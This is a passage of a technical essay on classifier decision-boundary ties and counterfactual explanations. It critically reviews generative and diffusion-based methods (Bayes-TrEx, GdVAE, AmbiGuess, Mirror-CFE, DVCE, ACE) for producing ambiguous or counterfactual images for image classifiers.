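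BenShmuel also found that the two classes moved closer together over the rounds, and took this as evidence that the boundary follows real differences between classes. This evidence seems weak, because moving points from opposite sides of a flat boundary straight onto it always brings them closer together, whatever the boundary's direction. In the two-pixel example, the distance between the classes falls from 2 to 1.99, although the boundary's tilt has nothing to do with the difference between them.

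Adversarial examples made for one network often fool another, even one with a different design and different training images. Shared predictive patterns explain this more easily than a tilt left over from random starting weights, because each network would tilt in its own direction. Together with the frequency experiments, this makes predictive patterns the better general explanation for ordinary image networks, although tilting may contribute.

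Exactly tied images should transfer less well between models than other adversarial examples. Freiesleben notes that adversarial examples further past the boundary transfer better, and a tied image lies on the boundary.

### Overfitting

A network overfits when it learns peculiarities of its training examples and performs much worse on new ones. Veglianti, Silvestri and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability vs. Counterfactual Explainability Trade-Off*, argue that the boundary of such a network winds tightly around the training points, so the average point lies closer to it. They show that as the boundary comes closer, a random change within a chosen maximum distance becomes more likely to alter the predicted class.

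Tests of the idea used two tabular datasets, one on drinking water and one on air quality. As training accuracy rose, the average distance to the boundary fell and random changes altered the class more often. Dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training to reduce overfitting, slowed the increase but did not stop it.

These results show that the boundary approaches the data during training, but they do not separate the effect of overfitting from that of ordinary learning. Veglianti and colleagues tracked accuracy on the training data, which also rises when a model is learning something useful. They found the same trend in logistic regression, whose flat boundary cannot bend around individual points. Ordinary learning could also produce the trend, since a boundary has to pass between the classes to separate them.

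Their measure also works poorly for photographs. Suppose the boundary is flat and lies at half the maximum distance. By their formula, a random change has a 26% chance of crossing it in two dimensions and effectively no chance in 150,528 dimensions, although a change in the right direction still crosses it easily.

A network can have a nearby decision boundary without overfitting. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues ruled out overfitting in their second artificial dataset because the networks classified every test point correctly. Overfitting may bring ties closer, but a degenerate tie does not show that the network has overfitted.

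The title of Veglianti and colleagues' paper refers to a trade-off between generalisation and "counterfactual explainability", by which they mean how easily one can find an input with a different prediction. They deliberately leave aside whether that input is realistic. By this standard, a network would be extremely explainable if an invisible change to any photograph could produce a tie, which seems a good reason not to use the standard for images.

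### Counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples

All of these mechanisms make a nearby tie possible, and the standard method for finding a counterfactual explanation looks for whatever is nearest. The same method produces adversarial examples. Freiesleben writes the shared problem as

$$\min_{x'} \; d(x, x') + \lambda \, d'(f(x'), y),$$

where *x* is the original input, *x′* the altered one, *f* the classifier and *y* the desired output. The first term penalises distance from the original, the second penalises distance from the desired output, and λ sets the balance between them. If *y* is a probability of 0.5 for each of two classes, the problem becomes a search for a tie. Nothing in the formula mentions whether people can see the change.

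When Wachter and colleagues proposed counterfactual explanations, they called an adversarial perturbation "a counterfactual by a different name", but they gave two reasons why adversarial examples make poor explanations.

One possible cause is an unsuitable distance measure. Wachter and colleagues object that research on adversarial examples tends to favour small changes to many variables, while people understand changes to a few variables more easily. They suggest dividing each variable's absolute change by how much that variable typically varies in the data, then adding up the results. This would fix the two-pixel example. The second pixel never varies, so any change to it would count as infinitely large, and the nearest tie would move to the point halfway between the classes. But in photographs practically every pixel varies, and the directions in which the data do not vary are combinations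 of pixels, which weighting pixels one by one cannot single out.

Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, argue that changing only a few variables is not enough to produce an explanation. They cite experiments by Su and colleagues in which changing a single pixel was usually enough to make a network choose a wrong class. People can see such a change, and no change could involve fewer pixels, but it doesn't explain the network's decision.

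The objection also applies to ties. If a network's scores change continuously and changing one pixel alters its answer, two classes must tie for the highest score somewhere between the pixel's old and new values. In the grey-level example, a sparse tie would require changing at least 500 inputs, each across the full range from 0 to 1. That is about 170 of the 50,176 pixels if all three colours change. The corgi would be covered in specks, so the change would be visible but not semantic.

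A more sophisticated distance measure may not help either. Freiesleben points out that adversarial images can look almost identical to the originals, so any well-justified measure should also assign them a small distance. This objection seems decisive when the change is invisible, because a measure that matches human vision more closely will penalise such a change less.

A counterfactual is supposed to describe a world that could have existed. Wachter and colleagues suggest that adversarial images lie slightly outside the space of real images, and conclude that counterfactuals need more research before they can reliably explain image classifiers. Browne and Swift reply that manipulated images are part of the real world, and that some adversarial images still fool classifiers when printed and photographed with a poor camera.

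The argument from printing is weaker for ties, because almost any disturbance will move an exact tie to one side or the other, while an adversarial image well past the boundary can survive some disturbance. A tied image file is still as possible as any other file, but the pattern of the change makes it unusual. In the grey-level example, random changes of the same size would typically alter the gap by 0.026, so a camera would practically never produce the required change of 10 by chance. The defect raised in the second reply is therefore real, but only if "possible" means "likely to occur", and judging that requires a model of what realistic images look like.

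Browne and Swift argue instead that the same method works for loans and fails for images because people understand what income means, while the redness of one pixel means almost nothing to them. They conclude that explanations of deep networks need meaningful internal features. Their hypothetical example is an explanation that a network would have answered "car" instead of "building" if a neuron that responds to hubcaps had been more active.

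People look at a tied image as a whole, and many pixel changes can together form a recognisable stroke, even though each pixel carries little meaning individually. Freiesleben cites methods that seem to produce meaningful counterfactual images without using high-level concepts from the network. Adversarial examples can also occur when the variables are meaningful, as in Freiesleben's imagined case of an applicant who obtains a loan by claiming to have two more pets.

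The pets example also shows what Browne and Swift get right. Suppose a bank's model gives "grant" and "refuse" equal probabilities when an applicant's number of pets rises by one. Pets have nothing to do with creditworthiness, but the tie would still be very informative because anyone could understand it and object to the model. A tie produced by an invisible change to an image may expose an equally irrelevant influence, but people cannot tell what it is.

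Freiesleben argues that adversarial examples and counterfactuals differ by definition. An adversarial example must be misclassified, but a counterfactual need not be, so a classifier that was always right would have counterfactuals but no adversarial examples. Both must be close to the original, but only a counterfactual has to be as close as possible.

An exact tie fits neither definition, because no single class has the highest probability and so the classifier has neither changed its output nor made a mistake. The distinction still applies just past the boundary. If a tiny further change makes the classifier output "bread" while people still see a corgi, the image past the boundary is adversarial and the tie is probably degenerate. Freiesleben also notes that some inputs have no true label, for instance because experts disagree about them. If a tied image is one of these, neither label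 would clearly be a misclassification. A boundary explanation needs this kind of tie, and identifying one requires human judgment.

Freiesleben defends requiring the closest possible alternative because a more distant one may include irrelevant changes that look like causes. For example, if an applicant's gender changes along with their income, people may think that gender affected the decision when it did not. But in a deep network, the closest tie often shows no visible change. Getting one usually requires accepting a more distant tie and then showing that the additional changes matter to the classifier.

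### What an invisible tie does show

A tie is a fact about the classifier even when the change that produces it is invisible. In the grey-level example, a particular change of less than one grey level reduces the probability of "corgi" from 0.99995 to 0.5. Anyone can check this by running the classifier on both images, without assuming that the gap is linear or knowing which mechanism is responsible. Someone deciding whether to rely on the classifier has good reason to want this information.

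The same image does not explain how the classifier distinguishes corgis from bread. The change to the image may disrupt a pattern that predicts the class across thousands of photographs, or it may depend on an accidental tilt of the decision boundary that matters only for this network. People cannot tell which by looking at the image or from the tie alone.

A report of such a tie should include the logit gap of the starting image and the size of the change that closed it. The slope of the probabilities at the tie is less useful, because softmax alone can make it steep. Panahi and colleagues prove that with three or more classes, the probabilities can even change more slowly on the boundary than on either side of it.

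## Searching only among images that a generative model finds likely

A search allowed to change any pixel can reach a tie between classes through patterns that no pen or camera would produce. One remedy is to search only among images that a generative model can make. Such a model turns a short list of numbers, the latent code, into a realistic image. A variational autoencoder (VAE) learns to compress images into codes that follow a bell curve and to rebuild the images from those codes. A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains its image generator against a second network, which is trained to distinguish generated images from real ones.

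Searching only among images that a generator finds likely leaves far fewer ways to reach a tie. A 28-by-28 image of a digit has 784 pixels, and keeping two classes tied typically leaves 783 independent directions in which the image can change. If a generator builds its digits from codes of five numbers, only four directions remain. A degenerate tie usually needs a precise pattern of tiny changes across the whole image, which a generator with five inputs is unlikely to be able to produce.

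### Sampling images at a chosen confidence

In *Sampling Prediction-Matching Examples in Neural Networks*, Booth, Shah and colleagues (2020) randomly sample images to which the classifier assigns the requested probabilities, favouring images that the generative model produces often. An adversarial attack might instead adjust a single image until it reaches those probabilities.

The same researchers refined the method in *Bayes-TrEx*. There, Booth and colleagues write the distribution they want to sample from as

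$$p(x \mid f(x) = \mathbf{p}) \;\propto\; p(x)\; p(f(x) = \mathbf{p} \mid x),$$

where $p(x)$ is the probability of image $x$ under the generative model, $f(x)$ is the classifier's list of class probabilities, and $\mathbf{p}$ is the requested list. The last factor is zero for every image that misses the request, however narrowly.

That factor makes exact ties impossible to sample directly. The usual method, Markov chain Monte Carlo, takes random steps through the possible images and spends more time where the probability is high. Tied images form a surface with no thickness, so a random step has no chance of landing on it. The probability is zero everywhere else, so there is no slope to guide the steps toward the surface.

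Booth and colleagues therefore widen the target. They pretend to observe the classifier's output through random noise with a standard deviation σ of 0.05, and ask for images whose noisy output could equal the request. For a tie between classes *a* and *b*, they use two noisy quantities:

$$u_1 \sim \mathcal{N}\big(|f_a - f_b|,\ \sigma^2\big), \qquad u_2 \sim \mathcal{N}\big(\min(f_a, f_b) - \max_{k \ne a,b} f_k,\ \sigma^2\big).$$

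The first is the difference between the two classes' probabilities, with a requested value of 0. The second is their lead over the most probable other class, with a requested value of 0.5, which an image reaches only if the two classes share all the probability.

The noise determines how far a sampled image may be from a tie. An image at 0.55 and 0.45 gets about 8% of the weight of an equally plausible image at exactly 0.5 and 0.5, and one at 0.6 and 0.4 gets less than 0.01%. The second quantity excludes the picture with probabilities of 0.2 for corgi, 0.2 for bread and 0.6 for fox. But it also gives only about 0.03% of the weight to a proper tie at 0.3 and 0.3 with the remaining 0.4 spread thinly over hundreds of classes. With a thousand classes, a lower requested lead would probably work better.

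The sampler moves through latent codes. It decodes each one into an image, runs the classifier on it and uses the output to select the next code. Booth and colleagues stopped after 2,000 samples for digits and clothing. At 1.18 seconds per step for MNIST, that is about 40 minutes for one pair of digits on a single graphics card.

### Which ties the sampler found

Booth and colleagues first tried the precursor on pictures of a triangle on top of a rectangle, for which they knew the true probability of every image. Wide shapes with a short triangle were houses, and slim shapes with a tall triangle were rockets. A classifier sorted them with 97.3% accuracy. When the researchers requested equal probabilities, the classifier gave the sampled images 51.0% on average. Some of these images had proportions between those of a house and a rocket, as hoped. Others had extreme proportions, such as a very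 low rectangle. The prior was exact, so faults in a generative model cannot explain the extremes. The classifier had probably seen few shapes like them.

The precursor was less accurate on handwritten digits than it seems. Booth and colleagues requested probabilities of 0.46 for "1", 0.46 for "7" and 0.01 for each other digit, and report an average deviation of 6.22% with a VAE. Their formula averages over the ten classes, so the deviations added up to about 0.62 per image on average. An image with 0.77 for "1" and 0.15 for "7" would deviate by that much, though its two probabilities are far from equal. *Bayes-TrEx* came much closer, with images that received an average of 0.49 for each of the two digits and standard deviations of 0.02 for "1" and 0.03 for "7".

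The ten classes form 45 pairs, and *Bayes-TrEx* also found ties for many more of these pairs than there were among the test images. For this comparison, Booth and colleagues counted a test image as a tie if the classifier gave two classes a probability between 0.4 and 0.6 each.

| | MNIST | FashionMNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs with a sampled tie, out of 45 | 38 | 28 |
| Pairs with a near-tie among the test images | 10 | 12 |
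| Near-ties among 10,000 test images | 12 | 162 |

So for at least 28 of the 38 pairs of digits, 10,000 real digits included no near-tie. The sampled ties for those pairs must be either rare kinds of handwriting or artefacts of the VAE, and we cannot tell which from the counts.

Some of the images do show a sensible change. In the precursor, most images tied between 1 and 7 had a short but visible horizontal stroke, and those tied between 8 and 9 usually had a lower loop smaller than the upper one. *Bayes-TrEx* extends this to a series by sampling images at eleven levels of confidence, from certainty about one class to certainty about the other, which Booth and colleagues call confidence interpolation. In the series from 8 to 9, the lower loop shrank toward a single stroke. In the series from T-shirt to trousers, two legs appeared as soon as the requested probability of trousers was 0.1,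 and most of the images in between had short sleeves at the top and two legs at the bottom.

A series like this explains more than a single tied image does, because a viewer can see which features change along with the probability. The sleeves and legs show what the classifier responds to, although garments like this aren't sold. But the sampler draws the images at each level separately, so slant and thickness also vary by chance, and a viewer has to look at several images per level. The sampler also matches the requested probabilities only approximately. When Booth and colleagues asked for 0.1 for "8" and 0.9 for "9", the images averaged 0.03 and 0.94, probably because images the classifier is confident about are much more common and the noise lets some of them through.

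After enough steps, the sampler's result also doesn't depend on the image it started from. This helps when surveying a classifier, but not when explaining its answer for one particular 3, because an image with tied class probabilities that was drawn independently of that 3 isn't an altered version of it. Explaining that answer would require adding a penalty for distance from the 3, or sampling a series of images and looking for a trend.

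Booth and colleagues acknowledge that their images are ambiguous "from the classifier's perspective" and that people may easily classify some of them, but they did not measure how many.

### Blurred ties and sharp images

The successful ties on digits and clothing came from a VAE, and VAE images are blurry because the training loss favours averages. Suppose that half the training digits near some code have a black horizontal stroke and half have none. If black is 1 and white is 0, the pixel value with the smallest average squared error is 0.5, so the VAE draws a grey stroke. Cross-entropy, the loss that Booth and colleagues used in *Bayes-TrEx*, is also smallest at 0.5. A half-grey stroke is a natural way to make a tie between 1 and 7, but it doesn't occur in handwriting.

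Booth and colleagues repeated the search with a GAN, whose images were much sharper than the VAE's. On MNIST, the GAN had a Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) of 11.83 and the VAE 72.33, where a lower score means the generated images are more like real ones. Ties became rare. In the precursor, fewer than ten distinct images remained for each request, and some of them looked like handwriting but were not digits.

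Either the sampler did not work with the GAN, or the classifier rarely gave two classes equal probabilities on sharp images. To find out which, Booth and colleagues trained a new classifier to give every image of a 0 equal probabilities for "0" and "1", every 1 equal probabilities for "1" and "2", and so on, with 9 paired with 0. With the same GAN, the sampler now found ties for all ten pairs. They concluded that the sampler worked and that the ordinary classifier rarely makes ambiguous predictions on sharp, realistic images.

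The control shows that the sampler can work with this GAN, but it was an easy test. For the altered classifier, every ordinary 0 is a tie, so tied codes fill roughly a tenth of the space. The ordinary classifier must also have ties, because its most probable class has to switch somewhere between the code of a 1 and the code of a 7. Those ties lie in thin layers between the digits, and a sampler that finds the large region could still miss them. The experiment therefore supports the view that the ordinary classifier's ties take up very little of the GAN's space, but it does not measure the fraction.

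If the GAN passes almost at once from a clear 1 to a clear 7, a classifier is right to be confident about nearly all of the GAN's images. The shortage of ties therefore doesn't establish that the classifier is overconfident, although the precursor interprets it that way. The evidence for overconfidence is stronger on CLEVR, a collection of computer-drawn scenes of cubes, spheres and cylinders. The sampler found no ties there either, even though the classifier answered only about 60% of questions correctly.

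### Moving to a tie in one step

A classifier that works directly on latent codes can avoid the sampling. Haselhoff, Trelenberg and colleagues (2024), in *The Gaussian Discriminant Variational Autoencoder (GdVAE)*, train a VAE and a classifier together. The model describes each class as a bell-shaped cloud of codes. For explanations, both clouds have the same spread, which makes the logit gap exactly linear in the code $z$:

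$$g(z) = w^\top z + b.$$

Moving a code by κ in a direction $v$ changes the gap by κ times $w^\top v$. To reach a requested gap δ, one therefore moves to

$$z' = z + \frac{\delta - g(z)}{w^\top v}\, v.$$

Setting δ = 0 gives a tie, and a target probability of 0.7 corresponds to δ = ln(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85. If $v = w$, this is the formula for the smallest move to a linear boundary, applied to codes instead of pixels. Haselhoff and colleagues also measure distance relative to the spread of each number in the code, in which case the best direction is the difference between the two classes' average codes. They call both moves local. A third move, which they call global, goes from the starting code toward the other class's average code.

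The formula guarantees a tie only for the code. The classifier must encode the decoded image before classifying it, and the new code usually differs a little from the original. Haselhoff and colleagues penalized this difference during training, but some of it remained. For each test image, they requested 19 probabilities from 0.05 to 0.95 and sorted the classifier's outputs for the decoded images into 12 bins. With the second local move, the output fell into the same bin as the requested probability 44.6% of the time for the digits 0 and 1, and 25.7% of the time for photographs of smiling and unsmiling faces. The mean squared errors correspond to typical errors of about 0.09 for the digits and 0.19 for the faces. With an error of 0.19, a face image requested at 0.5 would get a probability of about 0.31 or 0.69.

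Misses at a tie may be worse than these averages, because the probability is most sensitive to the logit gap there. Correcting them takes little computation. One can bisect along the line of codes, decode and classify an image at each step, and stop when the classifier gives the decoded image equal class probabilities.

Images become less realistic as their probabilities get closer to the requested ones. Without the penalty, most images end up near a probability of 0 or 1. A stronger penalty spreads them over the whole range but raises the FID. Haselhoff and colleagues suggest that this is because more images then fall near the boundary, where there are few real ones to imitate. For digits with the global move, the FID was 127 for images with a probability below 0.1 or above 0.9, and 140 for those in between. For faces with a local move, it was almost the same, at 86.0 and 86.6. This difference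 between digits and faces makes sense, since half-smiles are common in photographs but hardly anyone writes a digit halfway between 0 and 1.

The global move can produce a plausible but misleading change. The average codes for both smiling and unsmiling faces decoded into women's faces. A man's face that moves toward either average therefore becomes more feminine as its expression changes, and a viewer may conclude that the classifier treats smiling as female. Haselhoff and colleagues did not see this effect with the local moves. They take the averages as a sign of possible bias, and the classifier was slightly less accurate for men (89.9%) than for women (91.1%).

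GdVAE explains only its own built-in classifier. Someone with an existing classifier needs a different method, such as the earlier EBPE, which uses a GAN to redraw an image at a requested level of classifier confidence. EBPE learns from images that the classifier already places at each level. When Haselhoff and colleagues ran it on MNIST, the classifier was so confident that some levels had no training images, and EBPE could not generate images at those levels.

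### Generating ambiguous images without the classifier

The methods above start from equal class probabilities to find images that may be ambiguous. Weiss, García Gómez and Tonella (2022), in *Generating and Detecting True Ambiguity*, start from ambiguity instead. They call an image truly ambiguous if more than one class has a nonzero probability of being correct, regardless of any particular classifier's output. This definition doesn't require equal probabilities, so an image with a 99% probability of being a 3 would also qualify, but their method looks for balanced cases.

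Their first experiment shows why a classifier's uncertainty is a poor guide to which images are ambiguous. From the 10,000 MNIST test images, they took the 300 on which a classifier's probabilities were most spread out, inspected them by hand, and selected only 18 as potentially ambiguous. Some of the others were malformed, and some were ordinary digits with no visible reason for the classifier's uncertainty.

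AmbiGuess, a generator built by Weiss and colleagues, trains a separate autoencoder for each pair of classes. If one autoencoder were trained on all the digits, the line from the 0s to the 7s in its latent space might pass through the 4s. Training on only two classes prevents this. Training also pushes the codes of the two classes into separate clusters, for example around (−3, 0) and (3, 0), and AmbiGuess takes codes from the empty space between them. A network trained along with the autoencoder estimates the probability that a code belongs to each class, and Weiss and colleagues discard images for which the two estimates differ too much (by more than 0.25 in the test set).

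Images made in this way are often not ties for an ordinary classifier. Weiss and colleagues tested four network designs trained only on normal images. The two intended classes were the two most probable for 32% of the ambiguous digits and 14% of the ambiguous clothing. When the training data included similar ambiguous images, the figures rose to 95% and 87%. The share of actual ties must be lower, because the top two classes can have unequal probabilities. AmbiGuess is therefore better as a source of candidates than of explanations. A candidate that a classifier puts firmly in one class may still be useful, since it suggests that the boundary is not where people would hesitate.

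Weiss and colleagues also inspected 300 random images from each dataset. Few of the digits were bad, and the better ones merged features of both classes, such as an 8 that could also be a 3. One image meant to lie between 0 and 1 looked like a plain 0 with a barely visible slanted line inside it, yet the line was enough for the labelling network to give "1" a high probability. An image very close to a degenerate tie had therefore passed the network's check. Most of the clothing images they describe were overlays of two items, and they note that true ambiguity is impossible between most kinds of clothing. They judged the images themselves and left an experiment with other viewers to future work.

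Mukhoti and colleagues had used a dataset of ambiguous digits to show that entropy separates clear images from ambiguous ones. In their comparison, Weiss and colleagues found that 37% of the supposedly ambiguous digits in that dataset had unambiguous labels, which affects the earlier result.

### When a plausible tie is still a poor explanation

In *Generative Example-Based Explanations*, Vaeth, Fruehwald and colleagues (2024) distinguish counterfactual explanations from adversarial examples only by plausibility. They define both as close to the original image and classified as the target class, but a counterfactual's probability under the distribution of real data is above some threshold, while an adversarial example's is below it.

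A probability threshold excludes obvious noise, but it can let a degenerate tie through. In Panahi and colleagues' setting of two classes with random noise, the nearest ties of the best possible classifier can look unchanged. Moving a typical image to such a tie lowers its probability only by a small factor, while ordinary images differ from one another by enormous factors, so no threshold could separate the ties from the originals. The five-number codes in *Bayes-TrEx* probably did more to prevent degenerate ties than the weighting by probability.

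The weighting may even work against ambiguity, because a good prior favours normal-looking digits, which are easy to read. As the precursor notes, the most likely images under the VAE are mostly unambiguous single digits. Suppose the generator can make two images that the classifier gives equal class probabilities, one a typical 3 and the other an odd shape between 3 and 7. The sampler is more likely to return the typical 3.

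A plausible and visible change may also have nothing to do with the class. *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* (2025) gives the example of a classifier that switches from "blond" to "non-blond" when the hair darkens or a beard appears. It argues that choosing the realistic image closest to the original gives less reliable explanations, and that users need several different counterfactuals. A developer could learn something important about the classifier from a face that a faint beard ties between the two classes, but not how blond hair differs from dark.

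Sometimes the search finds no tie. *Bayes-TrEx* found none between 0 and 7, and Booth and colleagues note that the two digits look very different. There may be no plausible image between them, although AmbiGuess produced an image for that pair by adding the top stroke of a 7 to a 0, leaving both digits visible. The classifiers differed, so this does not prove that *Bayes-TrEx* missed a tie, but it does show that the result depends on which images the generator can produce. GANs in particular often produce less variety than their training data contains, and the sampler cannot find an image outside the generator's range however long it runs.

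A failed search therefore has at least three possible causes: no suitable image exists, the generator cannot make one, or the sampler did not find one. To help tell these apart, researchers can try a second generator or check whether any real test image comes close to a tie for the same pair of classes. A paper that reports sampled ties should also name the generator and list the pairs for which the search failed, because showing only the successes makes the boundary look more orderly than it is.

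### Diffusion models

*Bayes-TrEx* works only with short codes, and sampling from long ones remains an open problem. Researchers who want realistic photographs now mostly use diffusion models, which start from noise and remove it step by step. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026) describes them as the standard replacement for VAEs and GANs in this field. Adding the classifier's gradient to each step can steer a diffusion model toward a class.

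Recent methods of this kind usually aim for a class rather than a specified probability. *CounterFlow* (2026), which uses a related technique, flow matching, transforms an image toward a class the user chooses. Vaeth and colleagues maximise the probability of the target class while penalising distance from the original. *FiRe* (2026) adds a fixed amount of noise to the image, refines the result repeatedly and limits further changes once the classifier predicts the target class. Its images might therefore end up fairly close to the boundary, but on the target class's side. *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*, however, used a diffusion model to aim for equal probabilities, and then showed the images to people.

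In principle, changing the target is simple, because each step can lower the square of the logit gap, *g*², instead of raising the probability of class *b*. The gradient of *g*² is 2*g* times the gradient of *g*, so the update shrinks as the image approaches a tie and reverses if the image passes it. One would still need a condition to keep third classes below the tied pair, and would have to check the gap on the finished image.

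A diffusion model that works on pixels starts from as many random numbers as the image has pixel values, so it lacks the protection that a five-number code provided. A classifier's gradient can again introduce invisible changes. The denoising steps remove some of them, so ACE, a method described in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, passes the gradient through the noising and denoising process. DVCE corrects the gradient using a robust classifier, as *CounterFlow* explains.

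## Constraining how the image may change

A diffusion model that works on pixels can make invisible changes, so many methods for making counterfactual images also restrict how the image may change. Some steer the direction of the change, and others confine it to part of the image. These methods were mostly designed to produce images that the classifier confidently assigns to another class, so they need some adjustment to find images with equal class probabilities.

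### Projecting features onto the boundary

*Looking in the mirror* builds a method called Mirror-CFE on the linearity of the last layer, which makes the nearest tie among its input features easy to compute. Let $h$ be the features that the classifier computes from the starting image, and let $w$ and $b$ be the differences between the two classes' weights and constants in the last layer. The logit gap is then $g(h) = w^\top h + b$. Mirror-CFE treats the boundary as a mirror and moves the features straight through it:

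$$h_k = h - 2k\,\frac{g(h)}{\|w\|^2}\,w, \qquad \text{so that} \qquad g(h_k) = (1-2k)\,g(h).$$

The features reach the tie at *k* = 0.5 and their mirror image at *k* = 1, where the gap has its original size but the opposite sign. If the gap starts at 10, *k* = 0.6 brings it to −2. With two classes, the new class then has a probability of 0.88.

The formula printed in the paper divides by the length of *w* once, which is correct only if that length is 1. With the numbers from the earlier two-pixel example, *w* = (3, 4) and a gap of 10, the printed formula moves the features by (−6, −8) at *k* = 0.5 instead of the correct (−1.2, −1.6), so the gap overshoots to −40.

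The paper also warns that when there are more than two classes, another class may score higher than the tied pair, though it can't break the tie. The paper's remedy is to search numerically for features that swap the two classes' logits and leave the others unchanged, then move halfway from the original features to the new ones. Even with an exact swap, a third class can still score highest. For example, if the original logits are 10, 0 and 6, the logits at the halfway point are 5, 5 and 6.

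Mirror-CFE then trains a generator to produce an image with the new features. The unchanged classifier must compute nearly the same features and probabilities from this image. A second network penalises images that don't look real. When the researchers also added the usual penalty on pixel distance from the starting image, the generator learned to copy that image and add invisible noise that changed the class.

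They replaced the closeness penalty with what they call a triangulation loss, which ties distances between pictures to distances between features. If $x$ is the starting image, $x_k$ the drawing and $x_t$ a real image of the other class with features $h_t$, the loss asks for

$$\frac{|x_k - x_t|}{|x - x_k|} \;\approx\; \frac{\|h_k - h_t\|}{\|h - h_k\|},$$

with a tolerance of 20% in the main experiments. Suppose a 3 and a real 7 are 100 units apart in pixels, and the tied features are equally far from the features of both. An unchanged copy of the 3 is 100 units from the 7, so the loss requires it to be at least 80 units from the 3. Its actual distance is zero, and the penalty is large. For steps before the tie, the loss makes the same comparison with real images of the starting class.

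The loss controls how much the image changes but not what it shows. A half-and-half blend of the 3 and the 7 is equally far from both and would satisfy the loss perfectly, so the network that scores realism has to rule out such blends.

There is little evidence that the loss helps with ties. In an ablation on FashionMNIST, the researchers removed it and measured the share of images that the classifier still assigned to the new class after a slight blur, which should destroy invisible noise. For images short of the full mirror image, the share was 99.0% with the loss and 99.6% without it. The loss helped only at the full mirror image, where the share was 96.0% with it and 92.1% without it. The researchers also didn't restore the closeness penalty, so the ablation doesn't test the comparison that motivated the new loss.

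In the printed examples, all three digits had small, sensible changes to their strokes just past the tie, and a T-shirt turning into a pullover had gained sleeves. But the paper calls the images just past the tie adversarial for a coat turning into a shirt, a sneaker into a boot, and one type of blood cell into another. These changed visibly only as the step approached 1. In another example, the classifier had taken a 4 for a 9, and the top of the digit bent upward at a step of about 0.8, well past the tie.

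The class probabilities of Mirror-CFE's images are fairly close to the requested ones, differing by 0.014 to 0.024 on average. However, many images share nearly the same features, and the generator determines which of them a viewer sees. In one of the better examples, the classifier mistook a checked coat for a shirt, and the checks disappeared as Mirror-CFE changed the image toward "coat". This makes sense because many shirts in FashionMNIST are checked.

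### Borrowing gradients from a robust classifier

A robust classifier is trained so that small changes to an image do not change its prediction. Changing an image along this classifier's gradient toward a class tends to add visible features of that class. However, robust classifiers are less accurate than ordinary ones, and the classifier to be explained is usually ordinary. *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues, 2022) combines the two kinds of classifier in a method called DVCE.

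DVCE adds noise to a photograph, up to the halfway point of the diffusion model's schedule, and then removes it step by step. Each step also nudges the picture toward the new class and back toward the original photograph. When the nudges came from an ordinary classifier alone, the photographs hardly changed. One ladybug still looked like a ladybug, although the classifier's probability for "weevil" was 0.99.

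To get visible changes, DVCE takes the robust classifier's gradient and pulls it into a cone around the gradient of the classifier being explained. The cone extends 30° from its centre. If the robust gradient already lies inside, DVCE uses it as it is. If not, DVCE uses the direction on the edge of the cone that leans toward the robust gradient. Gradients with thousands of entries are often nearly perpendicular, and in that case the direction is

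$$u = \cos 30^\circ\,\hat{v} + \sin 30^\circ\,\hat{r} \approx 0.87\,\hat{v} + 0.5\,\hat{r},$$

where $\hat{v}$ and $\hat{r}$ are the ordinary and robust gradients scaled to length 1. A small step along *u* raises the ordinary classifier's score 87% as fast as an equal step along its own gradient. (If the two gradients are more than 120° apart, the printed formula reverses the step and lowers the score. This is probably rare, but an implementation should check for it.)

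One objection is that the picture may show what the robust classifier uses. Luu, Le and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion* that people want to know what the explained classifier has learned, and that a supporting model can obscure this. The nearly unchanged ladybug makes the objection serious. If almost nothing visible happens without the robust gradient, most of what a viewer sees probably comes from that gradient and the diffusion model. Suppose the ordinary classifier recognises weevils by a texture that people can't see, and the robust one recognises them by their snouts. DVCE could then draw a snout, even though the ordinary classifier's prediction changed mainly because of the hidden texture.

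Augustin and colleagues partly answer this. They explained three ordinary classifiers with the same robust helper, and the pictures differed. When the target was a church or a stupa, for instance, the roofs and towers seemed to differ between classifiers. If the helper determined everything, the building would have been the same each time. But diffusion models also vary such details by chance, so the comparison needs several runs per classifier, or the same noise for all of them.

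DVCE's main scores come from explaining a robust classifier directly, without the cone, so they don't settle the question. In that test, 20 people found the changes meaningful in 62.0% of DVCE's images, compared with 48.4% and 38.7% for two other methods.

### Filtering the change through a diffusion model

Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2023), in *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, use no second classifier. Their method, ACE, runs an ordinary adversarial attack but puts a filter in front of the classifier. The filter adds a little noise to the image and lets a diffusion model remove it, which also removes most fine adversarial patterns. The attack therefore has to find a change that survives the filter:

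$$\min_{x'} \; L\big(f(F(x')),\, y'\big) + \lambda\, d(x', x),$$

where *F* is the filter, *f* the classifier, *y′* the new class, *L* the classification loss and *d* a pixel distance. ACE then marks the areas that changed most, restores the original pixels everywhere else, and has the diffusion model redraw the marked areas so that they fit in.

ACE changed the classifier's prediction about smiling or age more than 99% of the time on small photographs of faces. On three pairs of ImageNet classes, it succeeded 47% to 97% of the time, depending on the pair and the distance measure.

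ACE's best evidence comes from photographs of real people. Its images suggested that one face classifier associated frowning with age and high cheekbones with smiling. Jeanneret and colleagues photographed a person with and without a frown, and the classifier labelled the frowning face "old" and the other "young". It also labelled someone with high cheekbones who was not smiling as smiling, and red make-up on the cheeks raised its confidence. These are only a few photographs, but few counterfactual images of any kind have passed such a test.

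A drawback of the filter is that the attack explains the classifier and the filter together. ACE runs the diffusion model on a shortened schedule during the search to save time. When the researchers passed the finished images of smiles through the full schedule instead, the success rate fell from 99.8% to 93.4%, so some of the changes must have depended on the particular filter.

### Other ways to do without a robust helper

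Luu and colleagues' method, ECED, first computes a heat map of the areas that support the classifier's original answer. It then uses the image generator Stable Diffusion to edit only the hottest part, setting the classifier's gradient to zero everywhere else. The trimmed gradient points less than 90° away from the full one, so small steps along it still move the classifier's output in the intended direction. Progress is slower, which Luu and colleagues consider an advantage because the extra steps leave more of the classifier's influence in the edited region.

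A threshold on the heat map sets the size of the region. All 100 test images reached the new class with a threshold of 0.5, and 95 did with 0.7, which leaves a smaller region.

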